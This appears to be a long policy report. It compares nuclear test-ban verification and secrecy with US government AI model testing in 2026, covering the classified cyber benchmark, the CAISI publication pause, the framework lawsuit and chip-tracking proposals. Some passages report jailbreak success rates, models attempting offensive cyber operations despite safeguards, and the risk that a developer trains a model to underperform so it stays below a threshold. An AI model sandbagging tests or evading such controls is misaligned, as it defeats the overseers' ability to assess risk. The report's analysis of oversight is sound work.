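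The accusation about Krasnoyarsk was much easier to test than the one about Lop Nur. The radar was a building the size of a sports stadium, so the evidence was still there when the congressmen arrived four years later. The evidence of a small explosion in a tunnel is a few seconds of shaking, some gas that decays within weeks, and a cavity that only the accused country can open to inspectors.

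## What does secrecy protect, and can outsiders check part of it?

Secrecy can keep a cheating country from learning what to hide, and it can spare a rival government from having to object publicly to being watched. These benefits usually come from hiding specific facts about particular sensors, and most of them fade as the sensors age. The US government has therefore been able to show outsiders much secret material, by giving clearances to selected scientists or by releasing data late, but it has nearly always controlled what everyone else could read.

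### What a cheat could learn

A government that knows the smallest explosion a monitoring network can detect can plan a smaller one, or muffle a larger one by setting it off in a cavity. The United States accuses China of doing the latter at Lop Nur. The treaty network's approximate detection limit is public.

Publishing the limit probably gave a cheat little help, though. Seismologists anywhere can estimate what a network will miss from the background noise at its stations, and a cheat also has to avoid the secret American sensors without knowing how sensitive they are. The government has also allowed a good deal of discussion in print. *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), a National Academy of Sciences report by a committee with access to classified material, has public sections on evading underground monitoring and on what other countries could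 gain from tests too small to detect. Officials checked the text for secrets before its release.

Showing evidence to the accused country is riskier. In December 1995 the American ambassador in New Delhi showed Indian officials satellite photographs of preparations at the Pokhran nuclear test site, and India postponed the test. When India did test there in May 1998, its engineers had hidden their work so well that American intelligence gave no warning. Some US officials suspected that India had learned from the photographs what to conceal, although it had other ways of learning about the satellites. The disclosure had also achieved its purpose for more than two years. Keeping the photographs from the public would not have prevented India from learning from them, because the ambassador showed them privately.

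The United States lost much less by accusing the Soviet Union over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was too big to move or hide. A government loses most from disclosure when the accused can easily change its behaviour, for example by encrypting a radio signal or working at night. Commercial satellite pictures, like those of the Chinese silos, have further reduced what governments lose.

### Surveillance that rivals can ignore

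The Soviet Union had tracked American U-2 spy planes by radar since 1956 and mostly kept quiet about them, partly because it could not shoot them down. In May 1960 it shot one down, and President Eisenhower publicly took responsibility for the flights. Khrushchev demanded an apology, and a summit in Paris collapsed. That experience explains much of President Kennedy's decision to hide the satellites.

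Some officials at the time thought the secrecy was counterproductive. They argued that some openness would remove the stigma of espionage and make the satellites legitimate, according to beSpacific's *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*, which reproduces a summary of declassified documents. Their opponents expected Moscow to react with hostility to openness. The Soviets did not object when President Carter acknowledged the satellites in 1978, but they had already promised in the 1972 treaty not to interfere with them, so this is weak evidence of how they would have reacted in 1962. Secrecy may well have helped in the early years, but officials kept it long after the Soviets had accepted the satellites.

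### Private talks

People often speak more freely in private. At the SALT talks in 1970, a Soviet official's remark about the SA-5 missile helped to answer a question that photographs could not. The National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control, created in 1980, holds off-the-record talks with similar groups in Russia, China and India. Outsiders cannot easily judge what those talks achieve.

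Governments can keep talks private and still publish the results. In the 1990s a commission led by Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, brought together officials from both countries' intelligence and defence agencies. Baker and Zall write in *The MEDEA Program* that Russia then held 85 per cent of the world's observations of the Arctic Ocean. Russian security agents had earlier seized the laptop of an American oceanographer, Sydney Levitus, at Murmansk airport because it held some of these data. Gore raised this with Chernomyrdin, and Levitus got the laptop and the data back. The two countries later published joint atlases, to which Russia contributed more than 1.4 million winter observations.

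Publishing a private discussion has sometimes done little visible harm. For example, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee released its secret 1979 hearing on SALT compliance after six weeks. But the witnesses were Americans talking to their own senators, so they had less reason to stay silent than a Soviet negotiator would have.

### Cleared panels and classified annexes

Several arrangements give outsiders partial access to secret work.

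| Arrangement | Who sees the secret material | What the public gets | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared panel with a public report | Selected experts | Conclusions and some of the evidence | The agency delays or cuts the report |
| Classified annex | Readers with clearances | The main report only | Readers cannot tell whether the annex weakens the conclusions |
| Delayed release | Cleared staff at first, then anyone | The data themselves | The data arrive after the dispute is over |
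| Scientists cleared to use secret data | Selected scientists | Papers and simplified data | Other scientists cannot repeat all the work |

The Academy's test-ban study used a panel with security clearances and included an annex. General John Shalikashvili requested the study in April 2000, after the Senate refused to approve the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999 and the Clinton administration asked him to look into the senators' objections. It covered the reliability of American warheads without testing, the ability to detect foreign tests, and what a country could gain from undetected tests. The State Department formally sponsored the study, and the Energy Department and three private foundations contributed funds.

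The committee started on 1 July 2000 and held all but its first meeting at the classified level. It finished its draft that December. The agencies then checked the text for secrets, the Academy's peer reviewers asked for changes, and the agencies checked the revised text. These reviews lasted until June 2002, three times as long as the committee's work. The Academy's president, Bruce Alberts, thought the findings were still current. But in January 2001 Colin Powell, the incoming secretary of state, had told senators that the new administration would not ask them to approve the treaty in that session. Shalikashvili had received a progress report in time for his advice to the president, but the public did not see the findings until after the administration had made that decision.

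The public report contains the committee's analysis, and the National Academy of Sciences describes the classified annex as an elaboration of it. Readers have to trust that nothing in the annex undercuts the public report.

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the second study, assured readers more clearly that its secret and public versions have the same findings and recommendations, apart from a few places where the public version paraphrases secret passages. The study committee had seen the intelligence agencies' 2010 estimate on the treaty. Security review was slow again. The Council submitted both versions for review in March 2011 and published the public one in March 2012, with some of the text still reflecting the earlier date.

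The committee concluded that American and international monitoring was more capable than experts had anticipated in 1999, and that the United States had no technical need to resume testing, according to a summary by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which campaigns on nuclear weapons. Eleven days after the study was published, the Heritage Foundation hosted a panel of sceptics. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012), the panel's transcript, notes continuing disagreement among defence specialists with technical expertise. Robinson and Foster had both reviewed the study in draft, but the Academies neither ask reviewers to endorse a report nor show them the final version, so being listed as a reviewer does not imply agreement.

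### Old satellite pictures

In 1978, on the advice of Frank Press, Carter also asked the CIA to consider declassifying satellite photographs. The agency decided the time was not right and released none. Gore, then a senator, asked again in 1990, and the end of the Cold War made the agency more willing. On 22 February 1995 President Clinton ordered the release of more than 800,000 images from the earliest spy satellites, including CORONA. They covered 1960 to 1972, before the civilian Landsat programme began photographing the Earth.

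Releasing the archive of satellite photographs did little harm to the intelligence agencies, because the cameras had been out of use for more than 20 years and the pictures revealed little about newer satellites. The pictures were still useful to science. Comparing a 1962 CORONA image of the Aral Sea with a civilian one from 1994 showed how much the sea had shrunk because of irrigation. But the release came too late for the arms control debate. Photographs of Soviet missile sites that might have interested doubtful senators in 1972 or 1979 became public only after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

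### Scientists with access to secret data

Gore's request also led to a CIA task force of environmental scientists with high-level clearances, later named MEDEA. The CIA set it up in October 1992 with about 70 members, under Linda Zall, one of its officers. *The spy who loved the planet*, in The Irish Times, reports that the plan met strong resistance in the intelligence agencies. Former members told New Security Beat that at first they could look at the secret images only in secure buildings.

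The satellites had been photographing military targets, so access to the existing images was not enough. The oceanographer Walter Munk told Zall that he needed pictures of the oceans to judge the images' value for his field. The agencies agreed to take about 1,800 new pictures of places such as glaciers, forests and sea ice. These pictures stayed secret at first. To release some recent pictures, engineers reduced their resolution to one metre and developed a method to prevent anyone from recovering the lost detail. The agencies had released thousands of such images by 1999.

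The group also persuaded the Navy to open its archives. From 1985 to 1990, the Navy's GEOSAT satellite had measured the height of the sea surface, which reveals the shape of the seabed. The Navy had declassified only the southern measurements by 1992, and it released the rest at MEDEA's request. Researchers then made the first detailed digital map of the ocean floor. Marcia McNutt, who led an expedition in the South Pacific before the release, said her team had been "honestly hunting in the dark". Declassified sonar records from submarines later helped show that Arctic sea ice had thinned from an average of 3.64 metres in 1980 to 1.89 metres in 2008.

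Baker and Zall helped run the programme, so their account is favourable, but it also shows how much the programme depended on political patrons. It ended in 2001 and resumed in 2008 with help from Senator Dianne Feinstein. The CIA closed it again in 2015, days after President Obama had called climate change an indisputable threat to national security, according to Defense One's *CIA Ends Its Climate Research Program* (2015). Nobody had cancelled the order to photograph certain patches of Arctic ice, so when the scientists returned in 2008 they found that the satellites had taken thousands of pictures while they were away.

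MEDEA is a good precedent for opening secret archives but a weaker one for checking secret claims. Its members used intelligence data to study glaciers and oceans, where no government accusation was at stake. The programme came closest to verification when it supported a 2010 Academies study of greenhouse gas emissions, which found existing methods too inaccurate to check the figures that countries report.

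### Do cleared reviewers stay independent?

An agency can influence cleared reviewers by choosing them, paying them, setting their questions or editing their report. The agency did not choose the reviewers for the test-ban studies. Alberts appointed the 2002 committee, which included Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos; Seymour Sack of Livermore; and Paul Richards of Columbia, who had publicly criticized official estimates of Soviet tests in the 1980s. Lynn Sykes chaired the 2012 study's seismology subcommittee, and Richards and Gregory van der Vink served on it, despite their earlier criticism.

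Panels chosen by the government have a mixed record. The Ruina panel's doubts about the 1979 flash suited the White House, but the experts the CIA consulted in 1997 told the government that its suspicion of Russia was wrong.

JASON, which has advised the government since about 1960, chooses its own members. In 2002 its sponsor, DARPA, tried to add members itself. JASON refused, DARPA ended the contract, and another Pentagon office took it over. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON, and the National Nuclear Security Administration took over as sponsor. JASON's independence has therefore depended partly on having more than one possible sponsor. The agency that commissions a study still sets the questions, as the National Science Foundation did for *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024).

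The scope of a question can limit even an independent panel. The 2002 committee did not address whether the test ban was in the country's overall interest, because nobody had asked it to. The Academy disclosed this, so readers at least knew what the study left out.

Control over publication seems to be the most serious limit. A cleared reviewer who thinks the public version of a report is misleading can object only in words that the agency will approve. The 2012 committee reduced this problem by stating that the two versions of its report had the same findings, because any member could have publicly disputed that statement without revealing a secret.

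There are also few suitable reviewers. Richard Garwin served on the Ruina panel and both test-ban committees, and Wolfgang Panofsky served on the Ruina panel and the 2002 committee. Five of the nine reviewers of the 2012 study worked at, or were listed under, the three nuclear weapons laboratories. These people knew the subject well, but such a small group may share assumptions that a newcomer would question.

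### The Corson report and NSDD-189

The government kept satellite images secret but adopted a rule against restricting most research it paid for. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American technology to build up its forces. They called for tighter controls on scientific papers and meetings, and agencies began to impose some. The National Academies studied the problem in 1982 with funding from the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation, scientific societies and private foundations.

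Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel. It accepted that the Soviets were acquiring a great deal of American technology but found that open scientific communication accounted for very little of it. It advised leaving university research unrestricted unless a technology met all of these conditions:

- It was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
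- It had identifiable, direct military uses.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or other countries that had it guarded it equally well.

For the few technologies that qualified, the panel suggested limits short of classification, such as letting officials see manuscripts before publication. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, left out this middle category. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the agency must classify the work. Officials therefore have to classify a project openly rather than quietly ask a university to hold back a paper.

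The directive protects a seismologist with a Pentagon grant who publishes a new way to estimate yields. It does not entitle the seismologist to AFTAC's recordings or require an agency to fund research that it could do secretly. It also makes an exception for restrictions in other laws.

### The directive in 2025 and 2026

The government reaffirmed the directive in 2001 and 2010, according to a presentation by COGR, an association of research universities. In 2019 JASON advised against new categories of controlled but unclassified information for fundamental research. Its 2024 report again supported the directive and proposed judging risks project by project, according to Taylor's *JASON Urges Caution in Adding New Research Security Controls* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) found that the framework had largely persisted. Newer rules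 mostly concern researchers, including their foreign funding and affiliations, rather than research results.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, follows the same approach. It describes American research as open and calls for automated vetting of proposals, continuous monitoring of funded projects and a ban on fundamental research money for listed Chinese military companies. On the day the strategy was released, the Pentagon announced that it had asked 30 universities and other institutions to review their foreign ties, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). The strategy also tells agencies to use advisory boards for advice and not let them impose requirements, even in effect. This rule would not have weakened the test-ban committees, which could only advise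 and depended on publication for their influence.

A grant rule that the White House budget office proposed in May 2026 could matter more. It would give political appointees the final say over awards, let them end grants that do not fit the administration's priorities, and stop grants from covering publishing costs, according to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists (2026), which opposed the rule, read it as limiting conference attendance and public communication to findings that an appointee allows. If that reading is right, officials could restrict unclassified results without classifying them, which NSDD-189 was meant to prevent. A seismologist who contradicted an official accusation would also have more to fear than Sykes did.

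The budget office received nearly 300,000 comments. According to AAVMC (2026), an association of veterinary colleges, the office indicated that the final rule would take effect on 1 October. The association also objected to similar terms in the National Science Foundation's draft grant conditions. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that by December the foundation had dropped some of its most disputed proposals but kept limits on international partnerships. Such limits could especially affect test detection, because the best stations for judging a foreign explosion are often in other countries.

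## Which government AI testing and verification research is open, and which is classified?

The US government keeps secret the tests it uses to decide which American AI models count as dangerous hacking tools. It publishes its tests of freely downloadable Chinese models, and it funds university research on AI safety on fairly open terms. Nearly all of this dates from 2026, and much of what the public knows about the secret tests comes from reporters and a lawsuit.

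### Testing a model and verifying an agreement

Testing an AI model means measuring what it can do. A tester might ask the model to break into a simulated computer network, or try to talk it into ignoring its safeguards. Unlike testing, verification needs an agreement to check.

Testing becomes part of verification when an agreement sets a limit. After the 1974 treaty capped the yield of nuclear tests, for instance, each government had to estimate the yields of the other's tests. A rule for AI models above a certain level of hacking skill would likewise require a test of that skill. Officials would also have to know whether the company had handed over the model it really uses and whether it was keeping others back.

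The US government has said little about verification. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor what they do, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The government's known work on AI models is therefore mostly testing.

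### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Its text is public, and it gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share the work on a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks on which testers compare models. The agencies also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether a model has crossed it. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

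The other was a voluntary framework for companies. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to partners, which may come before public release. Some news stories described them as running up to public release instead.

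The order says this part does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. Hours before the planned signing, Trump rejected an earlier draft that had a 90-day window. The White House adviser David Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying new models, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

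The order does not define a covered frontier model beyond its advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed this out to Congress and warned that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers don't take part. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company can decline the program but not the label. The objection is partly fair, because a company has no right to see the benchmark and so cannot rerun it. But the order attaches no penalty to the label, so its effect depends on what officials do with it in private.

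### The NSA as tester and customer

The NSA has the strongest position among the three agencies. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, noted in its analysis of the order that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration.

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies were taking part in the programme or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) adds that "access" could range from using a company's ordinary service to testing a model on classified networks.

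The agency also wants to use these models. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the NSA has been trying out Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for finding software flaws. It has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and has assessed how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA's experience of breaking into networks qualifies it to judge whether a model can do the same. But its interest in using the models also gives it a reason of its own to keep the scores secret, since rivals could learn from them how good its new tools are.

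### The order to stop publishing

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that publishes most of its work. The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

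A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

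As reported, this was an instruction to a government office and did not depend on classifying any particular report. It is harder to contest because the rules on justifying and reviewing classification do not apply.

### Why Chinese models still appear on the centre's site

In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That conflicts, at least as a general statement, with the centre's own website, where NIST lists three model evaluations that the centre published after the reported instruction. All the models evaluated are Chinese and open-weight, meaning that their developers let anyone download the parameters and run the models.

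| Model and developer | Published | Among the findings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek | Spring 2026, before the order | About eight months behind leading American models |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | 17 July 2026 | Possibly harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | July 2026, with the UK AI Security Institute | Better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws |
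| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | 17 September 2026 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The first row comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

No official has publicly explained the difference. The pause may have ended after a few weeks, at least for Chinese models, or officials may never have meant it to cover them. The site lists no new evaluation devoted to an American model.

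The government can write about open-weight models more easily because anyone can download and test them, so their abilities cannot stay secret for long. In August the White House told developers that the voluntary programme would not include open-weight models. That same day Cairncross was promoting American open-source AI for use around the world, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The administration also has a political reason to publish, because the reports warn American businesses about Chinese products.

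These reports are detailed enough for outsiders to check. The GLM-5.2 assessment has appendices on the benchmarks, the test set-up and the statistics. It puts American and Chinese models on one scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten (NIST (2026)). A model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91 per cent of the time after such a gain. The published charts therefore include American models, for comparison with the Chinese ones.

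Twelve days after the centre's report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presented separate tests of the model done at Anthropic. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic sells competing models and had an interest in that result. But outsiders can check it by downloading GLM-5.3 and testing it themselves, which they cannot do for an NSA score.

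### What was public before the order

The centre has not published most of its work on American models. In May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, the Miami Herald reported. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it early access to their models but did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. Exceptions include the joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that the centre and its British counterpart published in 2024.

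The 2026 instruction therefore ended the publication of what had been a small number of results about American models. The bigger change was in the reason for secrecy, which until then had mostly been to protect companies' commercial information. A company could agree to publication in those cases, but its consent is not enough once a security agency has classified a result.

The centre still publishes on methods. In late 2026 it was seeking comments by 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much an AI model improves a person's performance at a task. It had also issued practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Seismologists in the 1960s had much the same arrangement, with methods published and AFTAC's results kept secret.

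### Objections in Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science office on 30 June. The letter, in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd accepted that foreign governments might steal American technology and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that outside testing groups and companies build on the centre's findings, and that its reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared 17 days after the letter, though nothing links the two events.

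Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained to the commerce secretary on 13 August that the centre had reportedly dropped the question of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points from its latest reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026)). The administration's own AI Action Plan had told the centre to study that question and publish its findings as appropriate. The GLM-5.2 report fits his complaint, since CAISI gave its scope as capabilities, security and safeguards. Security concerns do not explain the omission well, because a finding that a Chinese chatbot avoids certain political subjects would not help anyone attack a network.

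Khanna also asked why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies from public view, and why its leaders kept leaving. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, led the centre for four days in April. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July. The director of NIST has run it since.

The Associated Press reported in November that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told the AP they feared the White House might tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

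The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. That is too little to take over the NSA's testing, whatever the White House decided about publication.

### The lawsuit over the framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework at about the time the order required. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that it would stay private and that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Officials went through it with industry staff on 4 August. Uninvited companies did not know what it contained, and it was unclear whether any allied government would qualify as a trusted partner.

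Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over the use of executive power, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group supports rigorous testing of advanced models. It objects that the administration was choosing which products companies could release, and to whom, without legislation or outside oversight. The suit calls this a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

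The government responded quickly at first, sending 132 pages of records by mid-September. The group shared them with the commentator Gary Marcus. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the framework was now "very partly" public. The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, apparently the clearinghouse the order created for sharing information on software flaws.

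On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything, despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. With its refusal, the office provided an index of the records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises.

| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Grounds |
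|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

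The earliest message went out on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving early customers for at least one covered model before they had finished writing the rules. This gives some support to Protect Democracy's claim that the government helps decide who gets a new model, although the order provides for choosing partners jointly.

The government pointed only to the draft order for the legal authority. It withheld that record without claiming national security grounds, so the public cannot read the administration's legal reasoning, for reasons unrelated to protecting a test. By early November, no court ruling on the refusal had appeared.

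### Models rejected in private

On 6 December Axios reported that the programme was stricter in practice than on paper. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime and could not fully explain why officials keep it quiet.

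The story names none of the models and gives no dates, so readers can't tell whether "rejected" means a formal decision or strong advice that a company chose to follow. The claim is still plausible, because the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service mentions. A company that depends on government contracts and export permissions may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

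VandeHei also reported a case in which secrecy may have helped. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISSI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause that work, though it is unclear whether they all did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. This stayed secret for months, and then the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to stronger encryption and issued instructions for doing so. VandeHei approved of how the government had handled the matter.

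Private handling gave officials time to prepare a warning before attackers knew where to look. Researchers commonly handle software flaws in much the same way, keeping them private until there is a repair. The case is less relevant to the secrecy of a test's threshold or a programme's rules, because the government has not said when, or whether, it will disclose them.

### How strong are the reasons for secrecy?

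In its letter to Protect Democracy, the government said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This wording is close to the standard for Top Secret classification.

There is a good case for protecting the list of trusted partners. The government said it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. Attackers would also like to know which organisations have early access to a powerful hacking model.

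There is also a reasonable case for classifying the benchmark. Its tasks might include working attacks on real software. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model on them, or train it to do badly and stay under the threshold. Officials have not made that second argument in public, but any tester who reuses the same questions faces the problem. It justifies hiding the tasks, but publishing a list of the models that crossed the threshold would not spoil the test, although it might show attackers which companies to steal from.

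The case for withholding the framework is weaker. The order had already described the framework's purpose and said that it would cover confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The seven-page document may contain the secret threshold, but the government could black out that passage. Instead, it told Protect Democracy that it could not usefully separate any part of any record. Officials had also gone through the framework with company staff in August, so either those staff held security clearances or at least some of the content could be discussed without them.

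The Congressional Research Service raised the opposite concern, that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems creates a target for attackers. Secrecy rules reduce that risk only if the agencies keep their systems secure.

### AI Forge

The day before Trump signed the order, DARPA launched an open programme with the National Science Foundation, working closely with the Commerce centre. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) presents it as a way to get universities working on problems that matter to the military but that companies have little commercial reason to solve. It began with three subjects:

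- Interpretability, or making an AI system's behaviour and decisions understandable to people
- Control, or gathering evidence that a model stays within set limits
- Adversarial robustness, or keeping a system working properly while someone attacks it

The programme's first 15 research challenges came from a DARPA workshop with eight leading AI companies and more than 15 chief AI officers from defence and intelligence agencies. The programme revises the list every six months. A second round of nine challenges added a fourth subject, AI assurance, which includes checking scientific results from systems that know more than human experts, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. GovSignals runs the programme's website.

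In *AI Forge Program* (2026), the notice asking universities to describe their abilities, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not computing costs. At that cap, about 13 projects a year would total $20 million, the low end of ARPA's yearly spending on university seismology in today's dollars.

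Universities send short proposals to Riverside Research, a nonprofit, which passes them to a Governing Council. The council invites some teams to present their ideas and chooses which to fund, and Riverside Research signs the contracts. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 13 government sponsors, 11 of which are military or intelligence bodies, including US Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies' research arm. So the sponsors have a good deal of control over the subject of the research, as they did in VELA Uniform.

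Projects in the DARPA programme must qualify as fundamental research, the category that Reagan's 1985 directive protects from restriction. DARPA wants teams to release their work under a permissive open-source licence. It encourages Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, and will consider equivalents. But in its notice, DARPA promised only that participants would share the results among themselves, "preferably" under an open-source licence. Such a licence lets people pass the code on but does not oblige anyone to publish a paper about it.

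Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project in the programme, and other foreign researchers need approval before their team presents its idea. National laboratories are not eligible. In its notice, DARPA asked each university whether it could handle classified work, but requested only unclassified replies.

Nearly 130 universities responded. In late August the website listed no active projects or published results, which is unsurprising for a programme that began in June. The programme's openness will be easier to judge once a funded team finds a serious weakness in a system that a sponsor uses.

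AI Forge is also the closest the government's open work comes to verification research. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's main page, tells AI companies that by joining they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems. Here, verification means checking that a system behaves as its maker or operator says. A tool that does this reliably could also help an inspector, but the programme does not check compliance with any agreement, and its challenges do not include finding undeclared models.

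### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's testing body publishes more than its American counterpart. It has continued to report on both American and Chinese models, and since 2024 it has made Inspect, its testing software, free for other laboratories to use.

The two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July shows the kind of detail they are willing to release. Part of it used ExploitBench, which divides an attack on software into milestones and counts the tasks in which the model reaches each one. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, more than GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model (CAISI). The institutes also reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during their tests.

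The milestones make the result more useful to outsiders than a bare rating, because a company defending its network can see how far into an attack the model usually gets. The report shows that a danger can be disclosed without publishing the attacks. American officials have not tried this with their own classified benchmark.

The British institute tests models before release with the companies' cooperation, but it also withholds some of its work. When it set out its approach in 2024, it said it would publish only selected results and keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. Readers have to trust the institute about what it leaves out, but they can compare the results it does publish with other people's tests of the same models.

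## What do the arms control cases imply for AI verification paid for by security agencies?

The arms control cases suggest that security agencies can pay for good verification research if outsiders can test it on their own data. Research on monitoring chips and data centres could meet that condition fairly easily. Tests of what a model can do are harder to open to outsiders, because publishing the questions can spoil the test or give someone a working attack.

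The United States and China have no AI agreement to verify. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that neither includes any means of verification or enforcement. The research below prepares for agreements that governments may never make.

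### How would inspectors check an AI agreement?

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation without declaring it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspectors' job into checking that the declared work is what the operator says it is and checking that nobody is doing large undeclared work elsewhere.

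For the undeclared work, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and companies are learning to spread one training run over many small sites. Inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and leaving cameras behind. Later, chips could report their location by answering signals from servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The weak point is the private key (a secret number) with which the chip signs its reply, because anyone who extracts it can fake the location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying such methods first on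 American export controls, where they would be useful even without a treaty.

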